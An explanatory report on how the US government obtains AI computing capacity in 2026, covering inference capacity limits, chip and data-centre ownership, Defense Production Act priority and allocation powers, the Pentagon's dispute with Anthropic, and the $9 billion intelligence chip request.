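# Government requests for compute and their effect on commercial AI development

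## What it means for a government to request compute

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. It consists of chips in powered, connected data centres. Governments want it for defence, intelligence and research, but private firms hold most of it. A government request for compute is any attempt by a state to get some of that capacity, from an ordinary purchase to an order that a company cannot refuse.

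In April 2026 a dispute raised the question of whether a government's own need for a model can limit how many companies may use it. The White House opposed a plan by Anthropic, one of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, to offer its Mythos model to about 70 organisations beyond the 50 or so that already had it. One concern was misuse, because Mythos can find and exploit software flaws. Another was that more users could limit the government's own access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal story. Anthropic rejected the second concern, and its spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement that appeared in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

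The officials' worry rests on the assumptions that all users of a model share one pool of chips and that Anthropic could not enlarge it in time.

### Training, experiments and inference

AI chips are processors built to do the many parallel calculations that AI models need. Nvidia's are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. A frontier project uses tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and each draws about as much power as a microwave oven. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that could do the same arithmetic.

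A lab uses its chips for training, which produces or improves a model; experiments, which researchers run to learn what is worth training; and inference, which runs the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. The share for research and training was higher in 2024, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that loses capacity can therefore choose where to cut. Users notice a cut to inference the same day, while a cut to experiments probably shows up months later as a model that is late or weaker than it would have been. Outsiders may never be able to trace that effect back to the cut.

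Inference also has a mechanical feature that bears on the April worry. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips serving Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, to many users at once. Each request has 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 1,000 of output. The rack first processes the input, and the speed of arithmetic limits that stage. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, and here the limit is how fast data can move out of memory, because every new token requires another pass over the model's weights. One pass can serve the whole batch of users, so they share its cost. With $B$ users in the batch, the time to finish everyone's answer, in milliseconds, is roughly

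$$t \approx \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)$$

A single user waits about 0.9 seconds. With 869 users on the rack, everyone waits 1.3 seconds, a difference few would notice. Beyond that point arithmetic is the bottleneck, so doubling the number of users doubles the wait to 2.6 seconds. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 130 users instead of 869. These figures are idealised, and when Epoch AI calibrated the model against real hardware, predicted throughput fell by more than a third.

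The officials' fear is therefore coherent. Extra users barely affect service for existing ones up to a point, but degrade it substantially after that. Searching large bodies of code for flaws reaches that point with fewer users because it involves long inputs. Whether 70 more organisations would have reached it depends on how many racks Anthropic had set aside for Mythos and how heavily those organisations would have used them. Neither figure appears in press accounts of the dispute.

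### Why new capacity takes years

Anthropic could have given Mythos more racks, but only by taking them from other uses or renting them. New racks arrive slowly. Nearly all leading AI chips pass through one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and a new TSMC plant takes two to four years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank CNAS. Memory makers face similar delays, and long contracts tie up so much existing output that some of it is unavailable at any price. The chips also need buildings and electricity. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor puts construction of a US data centre's shell at 18 to 24 months and the average wait for grid power at four years. Among the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, the time from breaking ground to one gigawatt of power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. After the roof is on, Epoch AI allows about 150 days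 to install racks, wiring and cooling before a building can start operating.

Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year and the world's capacity to serve it 3.4-fold, though Epoch AI estimates demand from imperfect proxies.

Only capacity that already exists can be reallocated quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in spring 2026 in which Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal sharply increased Anthropic's supply of compute without adding to the world's. Similarly, a government that wants compute this month has to get it from whoever is using it or has booked it, unless it can find idle chips.

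Supplying compute for classified work is even harder. US agencies run classified models on networks physically separated from the internet, and companies cannot quickly convert commercial data centres to that use, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The type of chip also matters, because the newest versions of ChatGPT need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell hardware, while Mythos can also run on the previous generation. Taking over a lab's commercial servers would do little in the short run for an agency that is short of classified computing capacity.

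### Who holds it

Frontier labs use a great deal of compute but own little of it. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, with suppliers taken from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Lab | H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Parent company |
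| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google; also SpaceX and CoreWeave from 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Parent company, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Parent company |

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government is a customer in this market like any other, and Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations stress that its national security agencies depend on AI infrastructure they do not own.

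A government can therefore send a request to three different recipients, with different results. If the request goes to the lab, the lab decides what to cut. But the lab may not be able to deliver everything it promises, because cloud providers also run the labs' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI points out that a lab may lack operational control over the chips used for this.

If the government sends its request to a cloud provider, the provider decides which customer loses capacity, and a lab could lose compute without hearing from the government. Amazon is an obvious example because it provides computing for both Anthropic and the agencies' classified networks. Google's position is more unusual because it designs chips, rents them to Anthropic and runs a competing lab.

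A request to the chip maker changes who gets the next delivery without affecting data centres that are already running. CNAS recounts a commercial example from March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and Nvidia moved its production slots at TSMC to a newer chip that OpenAI, Google and others had ordered. A government order could instead move production away from those customers.

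### Seven ways to get capacity

From the mildest to the strongest, a government can do the following.

1. Buy new hardware. The Los Alamos laboratory already had a supercomputer, Venado, on which its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model, and a $9 billion chip request for the US spy agencies would pay for more capacity of this kind. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged congressional leaders in a May letter to secure what he called strategic compute: dedicated chips, data centres, energy and operators, ready before the need arises. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI sells models that would run on such a reserve, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.
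2. Buy a service. The government rents capacity from a cloud provider, as the intelligence agencies do from Amazon, or pays a lab for the use of its models.
3. Accept donated credits, which are rights to use a company's chips, cloud or models up to a stated value.
4. Ask for priority. A company agrees to serve the government first when capacity is short, and it is free to say no.
5. Order priority. The main US instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a wartime mobilisation law that has become a general tool of economic intervention in the view of Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*. Under it a supplier must fill a "rated" government order before its ordinary commercial ones.
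6. Order an allocation. The government itself lays down how a supplier, or a whole industry, divides its capacity among uses.
7. Seize a facility, and run it with its existing staff or with new people.

When a government buys compute from a cloud provider, the provider still owes its other customers what it has promised them. The purchase instead affects whoever would have rented or bought next, who must wait longer or pay more. This effect is real when chip output is close to fixed, but it is hard to see because nobody loses compute they already had.

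Credits and voluntary priority can take capacity from existing customers, but only with the company's consent and within limits it sets. Credits may not affect those customers if the donor has spare capacity, and voluntary priority affects them only at busy hours. A priority order doesn't require the company's consent, but it displaces no one if the supplier can fill both the government's order and its commercial ones, so its effect depends on how full the data centres are. An allocation order is meant to leave some users with less. Seizing a data centre displaces every customer in it, including those whose work is unrelated to the government's purpose.

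Reallocation means moving capacity that already had a commercial use or that a company had promised to one. The April dispute over access to Mythos falls just outside that definition. *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Anthropic had "recently proposed" giving the 70 organisations access. Officials wanted to keep new users out, but no existing user lost access.

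### Requests for models and requests for delay

Much of what Washington asked of AI companies in 2026 concerned models, which press coverage easily confuses with compute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs the security agencies to work with industry so that their staff get the most advanced models "without delay", which is a request for access. The accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) also mentions building high-security computing facilities, which is a plan for new capacity. Neither passage contains a request for a lab to hand over chips it is using.

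Another kind of request concerns timing. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6.

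The three kinds of request can have opposite effects on a lab's available compute. Giving an agency access to a model hosted on the lab's servers uses inference capacity, while holding back a release frees some, at least temporarily, because customers aren't yet using the new model. A delayed launch is therefore poor evidence that a government has taken a company's chips. The April case is easy to misread because officials cited scarce compute as a reason for restricting access.

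### Four separate claims

Anyone who says that a government's demand for compute is changing commercial AI may be making as many as four claims: the government has the power to take capacity, it made a request, a company gave up capacity, and a product changed as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. A statute can establish the power, but the government may not use it for decades. A letter, a contract or a named official can establish the request, but the company may refuse it or meet it with new capacity.

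Proof that a company gave up computing capacity would not show whether its products suffered. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. Steady growth at that pace would replace a 5 per cent loss in about two weeks. In practice, capacity arrives in large steps, so a loss just before a new data-centre campus opens would hurt more than one just after. A lab can also protect its users by cutting back on experiments.

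Products also change without government involvement. Anthropic tightened peak-hour usage limits on its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2026, and CNAS attributes this to customer demand. Someone who knew only about the tighter limits and the US government's interest in Mythos could easily assume that one caused the other.

The evidence of a request in the April dispute is fairly good. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that an administration official, speaking anonymously, confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House opposed the plan. None of these accounts describes the use of a legal power or a transfer of chips. The objection concerned who could use a product, Mythos, but officials cited security as well as compute, and the reporting doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

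## What US law allows

The White House did not need a statute to object to Anthropic's plan in April 2026, but it would have needed one to compel the company or the cloud providers that host its models. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed early in the Korean War with heavy industry in mind. The Act's priority and allocation powers apply to services and facilities as well as materials, so they almost certainly cover chips, rented cloud capacity and data centres.

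### Whether the Act is in force

On 5 December 2026 the Act is in force, but most of its powers expire on 11 December. Congress has moved the end date at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The powers lapsed in October 2025. A law passed that November revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the annual defence bill then extended them to 30 September. On 2 September the president signed a stopgap spending law, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. That law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended the powers to 11 December without changing them.

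Four provisions of the Defense Production Act have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so they would survive another lapse. One of them, § 4557, protects suppliers that break other contracts to obey an order. Older statutes would also remain in force. During an earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the fighting in the Gulf War, the first President Bush used other laws to keep military orders moving, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act. That section covers goods for the armed forces, so it is a poor fit for a civilian agency that wants inference.

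### What the statute says

The main powers are in 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), which is reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Priority in contracts and orders*. The first, priority, lets the president require that performance of any contract he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence come before performance of any other. Performance of a cloud contract continues for months or years, so on a plain reading, a customer whose jobs are already running has no better protection than one still waiting for its first chip. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this queue-jumping power as the Act's workhorse, regularly used for defence purchases that include software and IT services. Extending it to inference would be a small step.

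The same clause lets the president require acceptance of priority contracts by "any person he finds to be capable of their performance", since priority would have little effect if suppliers could decline. It exempts contracts of employment, so the government can put its order for a model first but cannot use the Act to conscript the engineers who keep the model running.

The second clause covers allocation. The president may divide up materials, services and facilities for the sake of national defence, and the clause leaves the method, the conditions and the amount to his judgement. The Commerce Department's regulations, 15 C.F.R. Part 700, describe three forms that an allocation order can take, and each has a plain equivalent in compute:

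- A set-aside makes a supplier reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A cloud provider might have to keep a tenth of its racks free.
- A directive tells a supplier to do something or stop doing it, such as renting a certain type of chip to certain customers.
- An allotment caps how much of a resource a given use may consume. The government could set a maximum number of chip-hours for video generation.

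The regulations allow allocation only as a last resort, when priority orders cannot solve a shortage or would make it much worse. They also prohibit rationing at the retail level. This seems to exclude an order setting message limits on a consumer chatbot, though a cap on the lab's chips could have the same effect.

Under subsection (b), the president must make two findings before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes both. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence. The second is that defence needs cannot be met in any other way without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". This test dates from a 1953 amendment. Heavy defence buying can leave civilians competing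 for whatever remains, and the amendment lets the government share it out. An agency that wants a few hundred racks could hardly claim that its order would cause such hardship in the cloud market.

The Congressional Research Service writes as if the two findings applied to every use of the priority and allocation powers. The legislative history on the Counsel Stack page limits them to orders affecting the civilian market, which is the better reading because otherwise every routine rated order would need a presidential finding. It is unclear how much of the market an order must affect before it counts as "general distribution". It is also unclear whether the findings apply to cloud services. Congress added "services" to the allocation clause in 1991, but subsection (b) still refers to a "material". Chips are clearly a material, but inference is less clearly one, and a government lawyer could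 argue that the findings don't apply to it.

The findings are also easy to make. President Trump made them for medical supplies in March 2020 in a single sentence of Executive Order 13909. The sentence stated that protective equipment, ventilators and other health resources met the criteria, without giving figures on supply or demand.

Two other parts of the Act affect compute without taking it from anyone. Title III funds new production, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of this funding for oil refineries in October. A data centre built with such money would add computing capacity. Title VII lets the government demand information. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make AI companies report on their training runs and on the location and total computing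 power of the largest clusters. The order is no longer in force, but a government that wanted to allocate compute would probably start by asking again who has it.

### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department runs the priority system and lets other agencies, above all the Defense Department, place rated orders themselves. An order rated DO takes priority over all ordinary commercial orders, and one rated DX takes priority over DO orders as well. The Defense Department reserves DX for programmes that its secretary or deputy secretary considers most urgent. To be valid, an order needs a rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulations. An agency may not use a rating to get more than it needs or to get supplies earlier than it needs them. This limit is hard to reconcile with a standing reserve of strategic compute, which would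 be idle much of the time.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, with shorter deadlines in emergencies. The law gives it few grounds for rejecting an order. It may not charge the government more than it charges other customers for comparable work. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a cloud provider that needs extra networking equipment to fill a rated order has to place a rated order for that equipment.

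| Ground for rejection | What it means for compute |
|---|---|
| The supplier cannot deliver by the date | It must offer the earliest date it can meet. A promise of the same chips to a commercial customer is no excuse. |
| Delivery would interfere with a rated order of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted | It must again offer the earliest possible date. |
| The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | An agency that rejects the standard price gives the supplier a way out. Usage rules may or may not count as terms of sale. |
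| The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service | A provider with no classified data centres could refuse an order for classified hosting. |
| The supplier makes the item only for itself and has sold none for two years | A company that runs only its own models on its own chips could refuse to rent them out. |

The last three grounds are optional, and the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The own-use ground is also limited, because a company that has sold some of its capacity must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold in the past two years. xAI probably gave up this defence for roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents when it rented out Colossus 1 in spring 2026.

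A supplier that wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that rents out data centres, but the prison term matters to its executives. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance.

Under § 4557, a supplier is not liable for damages or penalties that result, directly or indirectly, from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud provider therefore has little reason to resist an order on a customer's behalf.

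### An order for inference reaches a cloud provider

Suppose a cloud provider has a hall of 1,000 racks. A frontier lab already uses 700 and has a contract for another 200 from 1 February. The provider rents the last 100 by the hour to whoever wants them. In early January the Defense Department sends the provider a DO-rated order for 250 racks of inference capacity for six months, also from 1 February.

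The provider has to accept the order because it sells this service and the department will pay its usual price. The lab's earlier contract is not grounds for refusal. If the order called for a classified network, the provider could plausibly reject it or, if it already ran such networks, offer a delivery date many months away.

The provider then has to find the 250 racks. The regulations require it to rearrange its schedule only as far as the rated order needs, and they do not specify which unrated customers should lose capacity. The 100 hourly racks are the easiest to take, because the provider owes those customers almost nothing beyond the current hour. The remaining 150 would probably come from the 200 that the lab has booked but not begun to use. That would leave the lab with 750 racks on 1 February instead of the planned 900, a sixth fewer, without stopping any of its running jobs.

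If the provider also ran its own AI models in the same hall, it could give up either its own racks or the lab's. The order leaves that choice to the provider, which may compete with the lab.

A lab that does rated government work is harder to displace than one that serves only the public, at least from the chips used for that work. If 60 of the lab's running racks serve another agency under a rated order, the lab should have passed that rating down to the provider, giving those racks the same priority as the Defense Department's order. When two orders of the same rank conflict, the one due first takes precedence, so the 60 racks would stay where they are even if the department wanted the whole hall. The department would still get them with a DX order.

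The financial losses are spread less evenly. The provider collects its usual price from the Defense Department and loses little. The hourly customers look for chips elsewhere. The lab doesn't pay for the 150 racks it never received, but it loses any revenue or research results it would have gotten from them, and § 4557 bars it from suing the provider for that loss.

Courts have not settled several points in this scenario. Large cloud contracts often give the customer a credit when service falls short, and it is unclear whether such a credit is a "penalty" that the provider no longer owes. The lab's own customers are a harder case. If the lab breaks a promise of guaranteed capacity to a bank, the breach results indirectly from the provider's compliance with an order, not the lab's. The lab would do better to rely on a clause in its contract with the bank that excuses failures caused by government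 action, if there is one.

### Compensation for the lab

The lab could instead seek compensation from the government. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and two Supreme Court cases arising from the First World War closely resemble the situation of a lab that rents its chips.

In 1917 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for the following year and told the company not to honour its contract with a buyer, Omnia Commercial. Omnia asked for compensation, but the Supreme Court refused in 1923 because it held that the government had taken only the steel, and that the loss of Omnia's contract was a consequence. International Paper owned a right to draw water from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls, and its mill was idle for most of 1918 after the government requisitioned all the power that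 the power company produced. In 1931 the Court held that the government had taken International Paper's water right itself and had to pay for it.

A lab that buys a quantity of cloud service resembles Omnia. A lab that leases an identified building with the machines in it more closely resembles International Paper, and so could Anthropic, which rents all of Colossus 1, if its contract is a true lease. The difference in compensation could be billions of dollars, and it depends on drafting choices that the parties probably made for other reasons. Neither case involved the DPA, and a court might reason differently about an order that displaces a customer for six months rather than a year.

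### Seizing a data centre

The DPA originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Taxpayers for Common Sense lists it among four parts of the Act that lapsed that year, along with controls on prices and wages. A president who wanted to take over a data centre today would need a different legal authority.

Under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a president could not easily seize computing capacity on his own authority. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike that he feared would cut off weapons for the Korean War. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, which the government conceded it had not met. It argued that the president had the power anyway, as chief executive and commander in chief. The Supreme Court rejected that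 argument by six votes to three.

Later courts have relied most on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. The president's power is therefore strongest when he issues a rated order for compute that stays within § 4511. It would be close to its weakest if he seized compute, since Congress once granted a general power to requisition and then let it lapse.

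Section 18 of the Selective Service Act is a partial exception. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner has refused a mandatory order for the armed forces. But it covers "articles or materials" that a plant can produce, and it is unclear whether a language model's answer counts as an article. The government would also have to pay. In 1951 the Supreme Court made it compensate a coal company for losses at a mine the government had seized during a wartime strike.

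### The threat to Anthropic in February 2026

The best-known attempt to use the DPA against a frontier lab concerned how the military could use the lab's model, and had little to do with computing capacity. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract that barred the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in a January memorandum, Hegseth had called for all the Pentagon's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.

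Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his analysis the next day. He argues that the legal answer depends on what the government demands. Priority access to Claude as Anthropic already sells it would be an ordinary case of putting the government's order first, and nobody in the dispute questioned that power. Claude without the contractual limits is harder to classify. The Pentagon could say that the model would be the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act, thought that neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government here, because the allocation clause lets the president set conditions.

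The government would have an even weaker legal case for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product. He compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA than the FBI had. But Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will say, and courts have not decided whether it does.

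The demands over terms and training, which caused the political fight, have the weakest legal basis. A demand for more of the same service, ahead of everyone else, would have drawn less attention and is the most likely to survive in court, but it would take capacity from other customers. Retraining would also use compute, but it would come from what the lab sets aside for training, so customers would not see the effect directly.

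### How far the power to compel goes

The wider disagreement is about whether the government can make a company supply something it doesn't ordinarily supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security take the broad view that it can. The statute's wording gives them some support, because it refers to anyone "capable" of performing the order, and a company can be capable of supplying something it has never sold.

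Baker himself doubts that the text goes that far. If Congress meant to make companies accept orders for unfamiliar products, he writes, the Act "ought to" say so clearly, and it does not. The president may compel acceptance only "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which reads like a rule about which orders companies fill first. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier turn down an order for a service it does not perform, although the department can override that ground. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical of agencies that find sweeping powers in vague statutes, and it recently used that reasoning, known as the major questions doctrine, to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

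The narrow reading seems much stronger for compelled acceptance than for allocation, where Congress used very broad language. That language is largely untested. Baker found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and he describes the wording as the sort that executive branch lawyers slip into bills "when no one is watching". A court interpreting it for the first time in a case about AI might well look for limits that the words don't contain.

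For compute, the two readings agree about the commonest request. Under either one a cloud provider has to rent chips to the government first, and a lab has to answer the government's queries first. They part over orders such as these:

- An agency tells a provider with only commercial sites to build and run a classified one.
- A company that has never rented out its chips has to open them to the government.
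- A lab has to hand over a model's weights so that an agency can run it in its own data centre.

Labs would not all be in the same position on the last of these. OpenAI has already made its o3 model available on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer, so it would struggle to argue that it doesn't provide anything of the kind. A lab that has only sold access through its own servers or a cloud provider's could make that argument more easily.

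A bipartisan House bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031 and let the president use its priority and allocation powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, two months after the threat to Anthropic. Its main sponsor also offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's draft *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August.

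The new condition might restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force at once. Still, under the bill Hegseth would have had to name, by Friday, an emergency that Anthropic's usage rules made harder to address.

### Pressure without an order

Hegseth also called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon later made that designation official. The designation marks a company as a supplier the government should avoid, whereas a DPA order compels a company to supply the government. Rozenshtein points out that it is hard to hold both positions at once, since the threat to use the DPA was based on the assumption that the military could not do without Claude.

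Anthropic challenged the designation with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another statute was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

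A designation does not take away any chips. It may even free some, because the Pentagon and its contractors stop using the model. It is useful to the government as a threat, and the possibility of a DPA order can work the same way. Baker observes that the mere availability of an authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". Rozenshtein similarly argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior.

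A company that complies with an informal request takes on more legal risk than one that waits for a formal order, because the protection in § 4557 refers to compliance with rules, regulations and orders. It may still have a defence. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines after officials informally pressed it to put military work first, and in 1976 a federal appeals court held that it could rely on those requests to excuse the delay. The Act also allows competing companies, under § 4558, to agree on a joint plan to meet defence needs, with some protection from antitrust law and from suits for breach of contract. In the 2020 version for medical supplies, the attorney general had to approve the plan after consulting the Federal Trade Commission. Cloud providers could use the same procedure to agree on which racks each would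 give up.

Informal pressure may leave no record beyond a phone call, but a rated order is recorded on the contract itself. The standard federal forms have a box that marks a contract as rated and gives its rating. Section 4511 lets an agency rate an order for inference, and only the signed contract shows whether the agency did so.

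## What budgets, contracts and official documents show

Contracts for intelligence work are secret, and few other government AI contracts are public in full. The public record consists mainly of presidential orders, agency announcements, corporate pledges and one secret budget request that reached the press. It shows the US government buying computing capacity and accepting donations of it, but not taking capacity from any commercial user.

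### The $9 billion request for intelligence chips

On 22 May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy AI chips for the spy agencies. Part of the money would pay for infrastructure for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, according to the version of the story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. That chip needs a great deal of electricity and liquid cooling, so an agency cannot simply install it in an older server hall.

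The White House had approved the money, but Congress still had to agree before it could be released. To get some capacity sooner, the administration was reprogramming $800 million, which means moving funds that Congress had already provided for something else. This did not take chips from anyone. Even with the full sum, the agencies would have had to wait a long time for Amazon and other providers to build classified data centres for the new chips.

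The agencies were short of computing power mainly because their earlier budgets had not set aside enough for facilities that could house current chips. New models also needed more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two before. As a result, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks, though the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos. They could do some work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. Those networks run in commercial data centres, so using them would put spy agencies in direct competition with commercial customers for the same chips. The Times gave no figure for how much the agencies use them.

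The Times's account of the request's size, its purpose and the White House's approval relies on unnamed current and former officials. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesperson, declined to discuss the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims", but did not specifically deny that the request existed. Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the intelligence agencies declined to comment. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief data scientist, spoke on the record about the agencies' need for the best chips and models, but not about the request.

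The evidence that national security agencies are short of computing is stronger than the evidence for the $9 billion figure. In June the president ordered officials to plan how every national security agency would get adequate computing, which suggests that not all of them had it. No comparable document supports the figure. Most details of the intelligence budget are secret, so Congress could approve, cut or drop the request without leaving a public record.

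### OpenAI's letter to Congress

Four days after the Times story, OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited it in his letter to congressional leaders about strategic compute. He wrote that such compute must be dedicated, ready in advance, secure, under government control and "refreshable", which presumably means that the government can replace the chips as they age.

Unlike a priority arrangement, dedicated chips take nothing from a lab's running capacity, but the commercial market never gets them.

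Lehane asked for something more lasting than a one-time appropriation, mostly because models improve within months, far faster than anyone can install new compute. The letter doesn't specify a budget or a number of chips, and it doesn't propose giving the government power to take private capacity.

Lehane conceded that "there are distinctions" between strategic compute and the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil. He did not list any, and some of them weaken his comparison:

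- Oil keeps for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years. The government would have to keep buying.
- Oil from the reserve goes onto the market, where it eases the shortage for everyone. Strategic compute would serve the government's purposes, and companies would benefit only indirectly, because an agency with its own chips has less reason to demand theirs.
- An oil reserve can sit unused at modest cost. Idle chips are an expensive waste, but if agencies use them fully every day, there is no spare capacity in an emergency.

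Lehane's example of strategic compute already in place was Venado, the Energy Department's supercomputer at Los Alamos, where OpenAI's o3 model was installed in August 2025. Because o3 ran on existing government hardware, the laboratory did not have to wait for new chips, and its work did not take up capacity on OpenAI's own servers. But by May 2026 Lehane was calling o3 the "then-frontier" model, which shows how quickly such an installation becomes outdated.

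He called Venado an exception and wrote that the federal government had "underinvested" in similar capacity. Two months later, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described the computing power that AI-driven science needs as something the national laboratories and other agencies already have. The two claims are compatible, since a supercomputer for open science is of little use to a CIA analyst working with top-secret files.

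OpenAI had a lot to gain from the proposal. The letter promoted two of its products, the Daybreak cyber-defence effort and a programme that gives verified defenders access to its strongest cyber models. More importantly, the chip shortage was keeping OpenAI's newest models off classified networks, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on the hardware the agencies already had. OpenAI's Pentagon contract didn't cover the NSA either, so it needed both a new agreement and new government hardware to compete for that agency's work. Independent evidence supports what Lehane says about lead times, but his view of how much the government should buy is that of a supplier.

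### The Genesis Mission

Companies have been most open about giving compute to the government in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to apply AI to scientific research. President Trump created it in November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order compares the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but it does not require any company to take part. It gave the energy secretary 90 days to identify the computing resources available to the programme, including those "available through industry partners". The secretary was to work with those partners through cooperative research agreements and similar arrangements.

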